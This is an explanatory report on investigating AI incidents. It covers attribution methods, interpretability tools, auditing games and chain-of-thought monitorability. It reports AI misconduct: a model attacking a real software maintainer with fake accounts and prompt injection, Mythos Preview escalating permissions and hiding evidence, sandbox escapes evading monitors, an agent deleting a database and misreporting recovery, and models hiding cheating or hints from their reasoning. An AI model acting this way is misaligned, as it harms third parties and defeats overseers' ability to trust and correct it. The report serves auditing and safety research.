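A low score can mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model already knew what it contained. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then asked them questions with six passages each, three from that collection and three from texts they had left out. They adapted four attribution methods, including ContextCite and TracLLM, to identify which passages the model had learned from. The best was right 52 per cent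 of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

This is a serious limitation for the advisory example. If poisoned fine-tuning had already taught the assistant to recommend the fraudulent product, a corrupted document making the same recommendation could score close to zero. The fine-tuning and the document are again duplicate causes, so the firm would need to repeat the test on the base model.

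Trinh and colleagues also measured whether the top passages were sufficient and whether they were necessary. They compared the model's accuracy with no passages, all of them, only the top ones, and all but the top ones. With the largest model, TracLLM's top three passages alone produced all of the improvement seen with the full context. Removing them lost only 44 per cent of that improvement, because the other passages contained some of the same information. A report that calls a passage "important" should state whether it means sufficient or necessary.

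A high score does not show that anything improper happened. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. The agent may need to look up her account number, and the result then strongly influences the payment, but the user still chose the recipient. Ahad and colleagues examined a score modelled on *CausalArmor* (2026), a defence that removes parts of the context in turn to see whether an action depends more on the user's request or on outside text. They rebuilt the score from its published description because code for the part they wanted to test was not available.

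In 24 matched cases, researchers moved a necessary value from the user's request to a legitimate tool's result without changing the authorised action. The action's score then looked more like an attack's in all 24 cases, with both of the models used for scoring. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. Any threshold that flagged no authorised actions missed most of the unauthorised ones.

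Adding rules about what the influential text may do can help. *AgentWatcher* (2026) uses attention weights to pick out influential text, then checks that text against written rules. In Ahad and colleagues' test, it reduced successful attacks from 16 per cent to none, but the agent's score for completing its tasks fell from 60 to 28 per cent. For the unauthorised transaction, the firm needs the permission records as well as the attribution, because only the records show what the client had agreed to.

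Which inputs mattered also depends on what the auditor asks. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cancels a flight booking. The airline's policy and the user's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the user's original request explains which booking it chose. A single ranking of the context mixes the two explanations. Liu and colleagues wrote 1,396 audit questions about agents' actions and marked the step in the record that answered each one. ContextCite and one-at-a-time removal, which both ignore the question, ranked that step first in 32 to 45 per cent of cases.

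Liu and colleagues' system, which does use the question, was right 64.5 per cent of the time, against 60.4 per cent for the strongest large model they asked to read the record. They ran the scoring methods on small stand-in models and marked the answers from the visible record, without replaying the actions. The figures therefore measure how well a method finds the documented basis for an action, which may differ from what caused the model to take it.

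### The case for using scores anyway

The best argument for attribution is that it saves work. If the assistant retrieved 50 documents, there are 1,225 pairs that might together have caused the incident, and replaying it 200 times without each pair would take 245,000 runs. An attribution method that narrows the 50 documents to five leaves ten pairs and 2,000 runs. If some of those five are harmless, the replays can rule them out.

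Attribution can also improve other tools by narrowing the text they check. DataSentinel, a detector of prompt injections, classed every clean long document in one test as malicious. When it checked only the three passages that AttnTrace scored highest, its false alarm rate fell to 6 per cent, but it missed up to 21 per cent of attacks, depending on the type. Attribution helps with ordinary debugging too. Google's AI search summaries once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the model's input included a joke from Reddit, and TracLLM can trace such an answer back to the joke. Once developers know which text is responsible, they can filter it out or change how the system retrieves documents.

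Anyone able to run the system can also test an attribution. If a passage mattered, deleting it should change the result, unless another cause takes its place. In TracLLM's tests with three injected instructions per document, attacks succeeded 77 to 96 per cent of the time. After the researchers deleted the five highest-scoring passages, the rate fell to 3 per cent or less. With ten injected instructions, five deletions could not remove them all, so the researchers repeated the procedure until the response changed. This took about two rounds on average and reduced the success rate from 79 to 1 per cent.

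Many deletion tests measure how much the probability of the original wording falls when a passage is deleted. Trinh and colleagues found that such tests favour methods that themselves work by deletion. The firm can avoid this bias by counting harmful actions, as in a replay, under three conditions: with each suspect passage deleted, with only that passage present, and with an equally long harmless passage deleted instead.

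## Examining the inside of the model

Replays and deletion tests can show that a passage made the assistant recommend the fraudulent product, but not what calculations the model performed on the passage before it answered. Anyone who has the model's weights can examine these calculations.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called activations, often thousands long, for every word or word fragment. Attention layers carry information from earlier words to later ones, and the other layers process each word's activations separately. The activations depend on the text, while the model's weights stay the same from one request to the next.

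A provider with the same weights and the exact context can recompute a model's activations, apart from small rounding differences, by running the recorded text and the assistant's reply back through the model. Sampling doesn't affect the result because the words are already fixed. A complete log of the context can therefore make up for the lack of special instruments on the chips, even though Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank activations as the most volatile evidence.

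### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one chosen property in the activations. To build one, an investigator collects activations from texts that have the property and texts that don't, then finds a list of weights **w** and a number *b* for which

score = **w** · **h** + *b*

is high for the first group and low for the second. Here **h** is the list of activations, and the dot combines the two lists in the same way as in the formula for influence functions.

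The provider in the advisory example could train a probe on descriptions of fraudulent and legitimate products and apply it to the activations from the incident. A high score would suggest that the model had information pointing to fraud, but would not show that the model used it.

Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first measures how well a product fits the client's request, and the second is 1 if the description has signs of fraud and 0 if it doesn't. If later layers choose a recommendation using only the first number, a probe that reads the second will detect those signs perfectly, yet changing it from 1 to 0 will never alter the recommendation. Only an intervention, which changes the activations and observes the output, can test whether the model uses the information. An auditor who reads that "the model knew the product was fraudulent" should ask whether the provider ran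 a probe or an intervention.

Probes are still useful when the question is clear in advance. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study in which a probe could predict whether a model's answer was correct, while the model's stated confidence was almost uninformative.

### Sparse autoencoders

An investigator who doesn't know what to look for can use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into concepts without being told the concepts beforehand. Single numbers in an activation rarely correspond to single concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have numbers and so have to overlap them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as

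**h** ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + *a*₃**d**₃ + …

Each **d** is a fixed pattern of numbers, called a feature, and each *a* is how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reproduce the activation accurately while keeping almost every *a* at zero. People or other models then read the texts in which a feature is most active and give the feature a label, such as "Texas" or "competitive programming".

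Feature labels are interpretations and can be wrong. When Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Anthropic's models add numbers (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025), they at first thought one feature detected sums ending in 5. It was actually a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could check every possible sum, but nobody can check every possible case of a concept like fraud.

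Features can also be narrower than an investigator expects. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and found no feature that was active for all twelve. If a provider reports that the "fraud" feature was inactive, the model may still have represented fraud through other features.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another on the way to an output. Anthropic published this method, also known as circuit tracing, in March 2025. It has four main steps:

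1. Train a replacement for the parts of the model that process each word separately. The replacement, called a cross-layer transcoder, does their work using features that people can try to label.
2. Run the incident's text through it. Wherever the replacement's result differs from the original model's, add the difference back as an "error node", which has no interpretation.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the next word. The method holds the attention layers' choices fixed, so these contributions add up.
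4. Remove the weakest contributions and group similar features by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph had a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer. It also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seemed to reason in two steps and use a shortcut at the same time.

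The researchers found that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases "existence proofs" and say that even in these, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement for Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. That figure covers only the parts that were replaced and leaves out how the attention layers selected information, which is also unexplained. For a smaller model, a replacement running without error nodes predicted the same next word as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded words that the original had predicted wrongly or with more than 80 per cent confidence.

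### Switching features on and off

A graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers can test that hypothesis by suppressing or adding features in the original model. In the simplest case, they change the activation from **h** to **h** + α**d**, where α sets the strength and direction of the change. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and added "California" ones, Haiku output "Sacramento".

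They also examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Features related to these flaws were active at the start of each of 100 short chats. Suppressing these features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent.

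In a third case, the model suggested chocolate as an ingredient for soup, another supposed preference of reward models. According to the graph, most of the support for "chocolate" came from ordinary recipe features and only a little from the features about reward models. Yet suppressing the reward-model features changed the answer to "vegetables". Such a test can therefore identify a but-for cause that is not the main source of the answer. Similarly, the document's 94 per cent in the worked example of replays was not its share of the blame.

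Lindsey and colleagues usually suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which goes further than removing them. An auditor should therefore ask what happens when the provider suppresses unrelated features just as strongly. Suppose, with invented figures, that replays of the advisory example produce the harmful action 31 per cent of the time without suppression, 6 per cent when the provider suppresses the suspect features, and 30 per cent when it suppresses unrelated ones. That would be good evidence that the suspect features contributed to the action. But if suppressing them also stopped the assistant from recommending legitimate products, the provider might only have found the features for making recommendations.

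### Auditing games and benchmarks

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to misbehave secretly and test whether investigators can discover how. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with their hidden-goal model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. Inspecting the model's internals does not by itself explain this result. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on access to the training data, which included invented research papers describing 52 flaws in reward models.

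Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so one game can't show how well a method works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised that to 58.0 per cent without access to internals. This tool had a second model write many pieces of text for the suspect model to continue outside the chat format. Tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession.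 Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although in one case they raised the number of successful runs from one to eight out of 16.

These success rates are generous, because the investigator could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be right, so a successful run could include nine false findings. One tool added a pattern meant to make the model more honest, but the altered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have. The investigator then followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

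### Putting activations into words

Reading lists of features is slow, so researchers have trained models to describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Training one takes fairly little computing time. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports 10 hours of processor time on a specialised chip for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours on a newer chip for one with 70 billion.

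The answers are harder to rely on. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites a finding that about half of the free-text answers in a set of safety tests were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, in which a concept is present in the activations but the oracle doesn't report it. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, the oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

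Researchers developed natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in text without needing a question about them. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation **h** into a short text. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and produces an estimate **ĥ** of the original activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared error ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖². The trained pairs accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

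On the hidden-goal model, automated investigators with this tool could find the root cause without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But when the investigators could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, they often looked up "reward model" and found the invented papers almost immediately. The new tool added nothing in that setting. This supports Staeves and colleagues' advice to examine the model last.

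A description can contain false statements and still allow a good reconstruction of the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the training never penalises a false addition if the reconstructor produces the same activation anyway. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early version whose descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, although simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. The descriptions identified the activation much as a serial number identifies a car. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that successful reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true of what the activation does.

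Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often made false claims about the text the model had read. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several nearby words. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they had no comparable way to check claims about what the model was thinking, which an incident team would most want to use.

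Better training may reduce the errors. Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) improved accuracy substantially by using another model to reward true claims and penalise false ones, but when they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026) limited the growth of false claims by training the reconstructor to predict a range of possible activations instead of one.

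### Do these tools explain ordinary behaviour?

Most of the successes above involve models with an implanted secret. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, claiming that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 when it returned 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs had misled the model. When an automated investigator changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

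Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They then let it also use sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. None of the three improved its predictions, and the result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google took its place. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

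Karvonen and colleagues suggest why these tools had looked better in auditing games. A secret that researchers train into a model shows up in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, such as the word "ship" in a chat about cooking. With ordinary behaviour, the cause is already in the prompt, so finding it in the activations adds little. If that is right, the tools would be more useful in the advisory example for finding poisoned fine-tuning than for finding a corrupted document.

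The researchers allowed the tools only to read activations, because an intervention would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. Their result is therefore not evidence against interventions. It suggests that an incident team with access to the model should start by replaying the incident with an edited prompt. Each of their full investigations included 5 to 15 such edits and cost about one or two dollars.

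### What internals have added to real investigations

Anthropic has used these methods to investigate misbehaviour found in pre-release testing. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes replied in Russian to messages entirely in English. The transcript showed only the switch, but descriptions of the activations showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The same pattern appeared with four other languages. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for faulty training examples, and they found ones where the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Retraining without those examples would have been a stronger test of whether they caused the switch.

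In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and never mentioned the discrepancy. From the transcript alone, this could be a deliberate lie about the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, with an "ends in 91" feature outweighing an "ends in 92" feature from the tool. The descriptions referred to deception only at the misreported number, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took as a sign that the model had registered the conflict without planning to deceive.

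The example closest to a security incident comes from Claude Mythos Preview. According to Bazzani and Mossing, an early version devised an exploit to give itself greater permissions and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. The transcript already recorded the actions, which would have been serious whatever the reason for them. The descriptions added evidence of purpose, but claims about purpose are the hardest to check.

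Researchers can sometimes check such a claim with an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a line of code in the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description of one activation to refer to a penalty instead, converted the change back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random change.

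Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tools were needed to think of the explanations. They found that in four of the published cases, including the Russian replies and the calculator, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. But an auditor needs to know which guess is right, and in the calculator case the attribution graph provided evidence that was not in the transcript.

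### Where the explanations can fail

More than one circuit can account for the same behaviour. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 6. One circuit could double the number and then triple it, and another could triple it and then double it. Given an input of 5, both produce 30, but the middle value is 10 in the first and 15 in the second. Setting the middle value to zero makes the output zero in both, so even an intervention can fail to distinguish them. Setting it to 10 does distinguish them, because the first circuit still gives 30 and the second gives 20.

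Attribution graphs have this problem in practice. For one prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven steps with one type of replacement model, and another type collapsed it into a single layer. They acknowledge that a replacement model could reproduce the original's activations perfectly and still work differently. The effects of their interventions agreed reasonably well with the graphs one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. An incident team can avoid much of this difficulty by making a narrower claim, such as "suppressing these features reduced the harmful action from 31 to 6 per cent", which is true whichever circuit connects the features to the action.

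Error in the replacement model matters most with unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on that text were error nodes, so they couldn't find out what had triggered the model's refusal. Attackers often write strange text on purpose, so this limitation is especially relevant to security incidents. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a method that needs no replacement model.

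The original graphs also couldn't explain why a model paid attention to one part of its context rather than another, which may be the main question about a prompt injection. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention a few months later.

Finally, a graph explains only one output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku often chose a rhyming word before starting the line that would end with it, but they saw this in only about half the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the other poems or their method had missed the planning. A provider should therefore repeat its intervention on several of the conversations in which the assistant steered clients, including some it didn't use to choose the features.

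### What an incident team needs

The team needs the weights of the exact model involved in the incident, the full context, computing power and people who can interpret the results. Anthropic and its collaborators released free circuit-tracing tools in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), but these work on models whose weights are public, and the program *circuit-tracer* also requires a transcoder already trained for that model. Training a new one can be expensive. The graphs these tools produce also take time to read, since even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

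Fine-tuned models can be harder to examine because the available tools may fit only the original model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalisers on fine-tuned models that hinted at a secret word but never said it. Without retraining, the verbalisers named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions in the text. An investigator can therefore find the secret by reading the descriptions at many positions, but could easily miss it by reading only one.

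The firm in the advisory example cannot do any of this itself, because it can access the model only through the provider's service. A firm that runs a model with public weights on its own servers could do it if it had the specialists. Examining a similar public model instead would be a poor substitute, as it can be when tracing injected text.

The firm can still supply the recorded context and ask the provider how often the model acts harmfully with and without each intervention. An independent assessor with access to the model would need to check the results.

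## The model's own account of its reasons

The firm in the advisory example cannot look inside the provider's model, but it can ask the assistant why it recommended the fraudulent product. The firm may also have saved text that the model wrote before making the recommendation. An auditor can read both without technical help, and both resemble a witness statement, so the auditor can easily give them too much weight.

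### Which text the firm has

A language model produces each word from all the words before it, so reasoning it writes before an action can affect the action, while an explanation it writes afterwards cannot. Many providers hide the original reasoning and return a summary, often written by another model.

| Text | When the model writes it | Can the firm log it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Before the action | Usually only if the firm runs the model itself |
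| Provider's summary | From the raw text, once some of it exists | Usually, if the firm requests and saves it |
| Explanation on request | After the action | Always, since it is an ordinary answer |

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains why providers withhold the raw text. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The paper recommends that providers give access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and evaluators working inside the companies. The firm in the advisory example probably has only summaries, so it should ask the provider early to preserve the raw text.

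A summary of a model's reasoning can mislead readers without their noticing. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that a summary may drop hedging, changes of direction and self-corrections, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, but does not measure how often this happens. The final answer can leave out even more. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models' reasoning often acknowledged a hint that their answers never mentioned.

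### The hint experiment

Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought is faithful by planting a cause and checking whether the model admits it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue added, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to B.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it admits that the cue played a part.

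If the answer changed 200 times and the reasoning disclosed the cue in 50 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 25 per cent. Comparing answers with and without the cue is a but-for test, so it gives researchers evidence about the cause that doesn't depend on the model's account. Sampling alone would have changed some answers, and a careful study allows for that.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they arranged the example questions so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose (A) on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

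Those models lacked the long reasoning stage of later ones. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested two models that had it. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. The researchers also trained a model on tasks where it could earn a high score by cheating. It learned to cheat on nearly every question, but in most of the tasks its reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

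Newer models still leave a lot out of their explanations. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models acknowledged a planted hint in 20.7 per cent of 1,908 trials. That figure includes trials where the hint didn't change the answer, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

Most of these experiments put the cue in the user's message, but in the advisory example the suspect text was in a retrieved document. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models identically worded information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in a tool result. They checked whether the answer took the user's side and whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it. All 15 models stated that decision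 less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points.

They also calculated how often a model followed a cue without recording the decision:

silent use = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 40 per cent of those state the decision to follow it, the rate of silent use is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent. In every model, silent use was higher for cues in tool results than for cues in user messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. However, the cues were preferences, and models might comment more often on a hidden order to move money. The researchers also wrote the tool calls themselves.

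The rates depend on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me*, two automatic methods scored the same reasoning as 69.7 and 82.6 per cent faithful. A high rate can also be misleading, because a model could mention a cue that had no effect on its answer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes ways of altering a model's activations so that it mentions cues more often, but points out that the change may simply draw the model's attention to the cue.

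### Why the reasoning can still be useful

A model can use the hints in these experiments, such as a professor's answer, without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may have no effect on its answer. If a task takes so many steps that the model has to write down intermediate results, completing it depends on at least some of that text. Korbak and a large group of researchers from several companies and institutes made this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in July 2025. They called the readable text a "fragile" opportunity because future training methods or designs could remove it.

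The evaluation organisation METR tested the idea in August 2025 by repeating the hint experiment with clues that took work to use. When a clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning, the reasoning almost always showed the model using it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, published that December, measured how well a second model could detect misbehaviour in a wide range of tests. The second model generally did much better when it read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has said its reasoning monitor, had it been running, would probably have caught its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

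In the advisory example, this makes the reasoning more useful for explaining the transaction than for explaining the steering. The assistant had to find an account, choose an amount and call the payment tool, and it may have planned those steps in writing. But it could steer someone to a fraudulent product by naming it in one sentence, without any reasoning.

The reader must also be able to judge the text. Li and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to assess another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The judges had the code, the model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer. Their combined verdict was exactly right 42 per cent of the time, whereas always choosing the most common verdict would have been right 53 per cent of the time. Across the three models whose work they assessed, the judges marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

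Hint experiments also test for only one kind of unfaithful reasoning, in which the model settles on an answer and then writes a justification. Davies and Bearman list two others. In the first, the model needs to write something to compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers test for this by changing or deleting parts of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as expected. In the second, the wording carries a hidden code, which researchers test for by paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the model does worse. No leading developer publishes results for a full set of these tests, so an auditor should ask which ones the provider ran on the model in question.

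### Training that rewards tidy reasoning

If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave the harmful parts out of its written reasoning without changing what it does. OpenAI found this in experiments published in March 2025. A monitor that read the model's reasoning was very good at catching it cheating on coding tests. When OpenAI penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model kept cheating but mentioned it less.

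OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading the reasoning directly. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally broken this policy. Using a new automated check, it found that graders had seen the reasoning during some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, several "Instant" models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined the evidence and mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

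Anthropic has accidentally exposed its models' chains of thought to the reward calculation during training more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of the chains of thought while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error went unnoticed for a long time. An auditor should ask the provider whether this happened to the model involved in an incident, because the firm's own logs would not show it.

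However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that rewarding reasoning for being informative made models easier to monitor, and links this to better faithfulness. Whether the improvement survives further training is still unknown.

### AISI's December 2026 study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reported on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

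The most important result for investigators is that models can now solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The argument that difficult behaviour leaves a written trace therefore applies to fewer behaviours than it did in 2025, and it probably no longer applies to planning a bank transfer.

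AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. By September, OpenAI had reported much better control in Astra. It notes that its evidence comes largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in a code.

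In a separate AISI experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Even so, records of actions and of reasoning may both be getting less informative.

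Many models also write that they may be in a test. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic obtained by examining activations. In 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made. The analysis did not establish how the model would have behaved without that awareness. An investigator who replays an incident may therefore get reasoning that differs from the original, and the new text may not show why.

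### Testing a stated reason after a real incident

One of AISI's incidents shows how investigators can check a model's stated reason. In July 2026, the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection.

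In the model's reasoning, its targets are called "personas", meaning invented characters in the exercise. Taken at face value, this means the model attacked because it mistook real targets for fictional ones.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation. On long tasks, the software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers took such a summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was real, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked it directly whether an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise.

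After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 additions, it went on to attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

If the attack had depended on a reasonable mistake about who the maintainer was, the extra evidence should have prevented it. Järviniemi and colleagues think the results fit "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task. The model's written arguments support this interpretation. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified favoured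 the view that the maintainer was simulated.

Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models. The models' reasoning explicitly discussed harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model.

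### Asking the model afterwards

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it not to make changes without permission. When he asked what had happened, it replied that it had "panicked" and that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

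Lemkin could check the claim about recovery by trying it, because it concerned software outside the model. He had no similar way to check the claim about panic. People often write that they panicked when they apologise for a serious mistake, so a model trained on human writing could say the same whatever had led to the deletion. An incident team should immediately check a model's claims about outside software, and leave claims like the one about panic out of its findings.

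Models often agree with an explanation that an investigator suggests. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, models acknowledged only about a fifth of the hints in their reasoning, but 99.4 per cent confirmed noticing the hint when asked afterwards. They may not have been remembering it, because the hint was still in the conversation and a model could find it by rereading the text. Even if a model did notice the hint earlier, it may not have relied on it.

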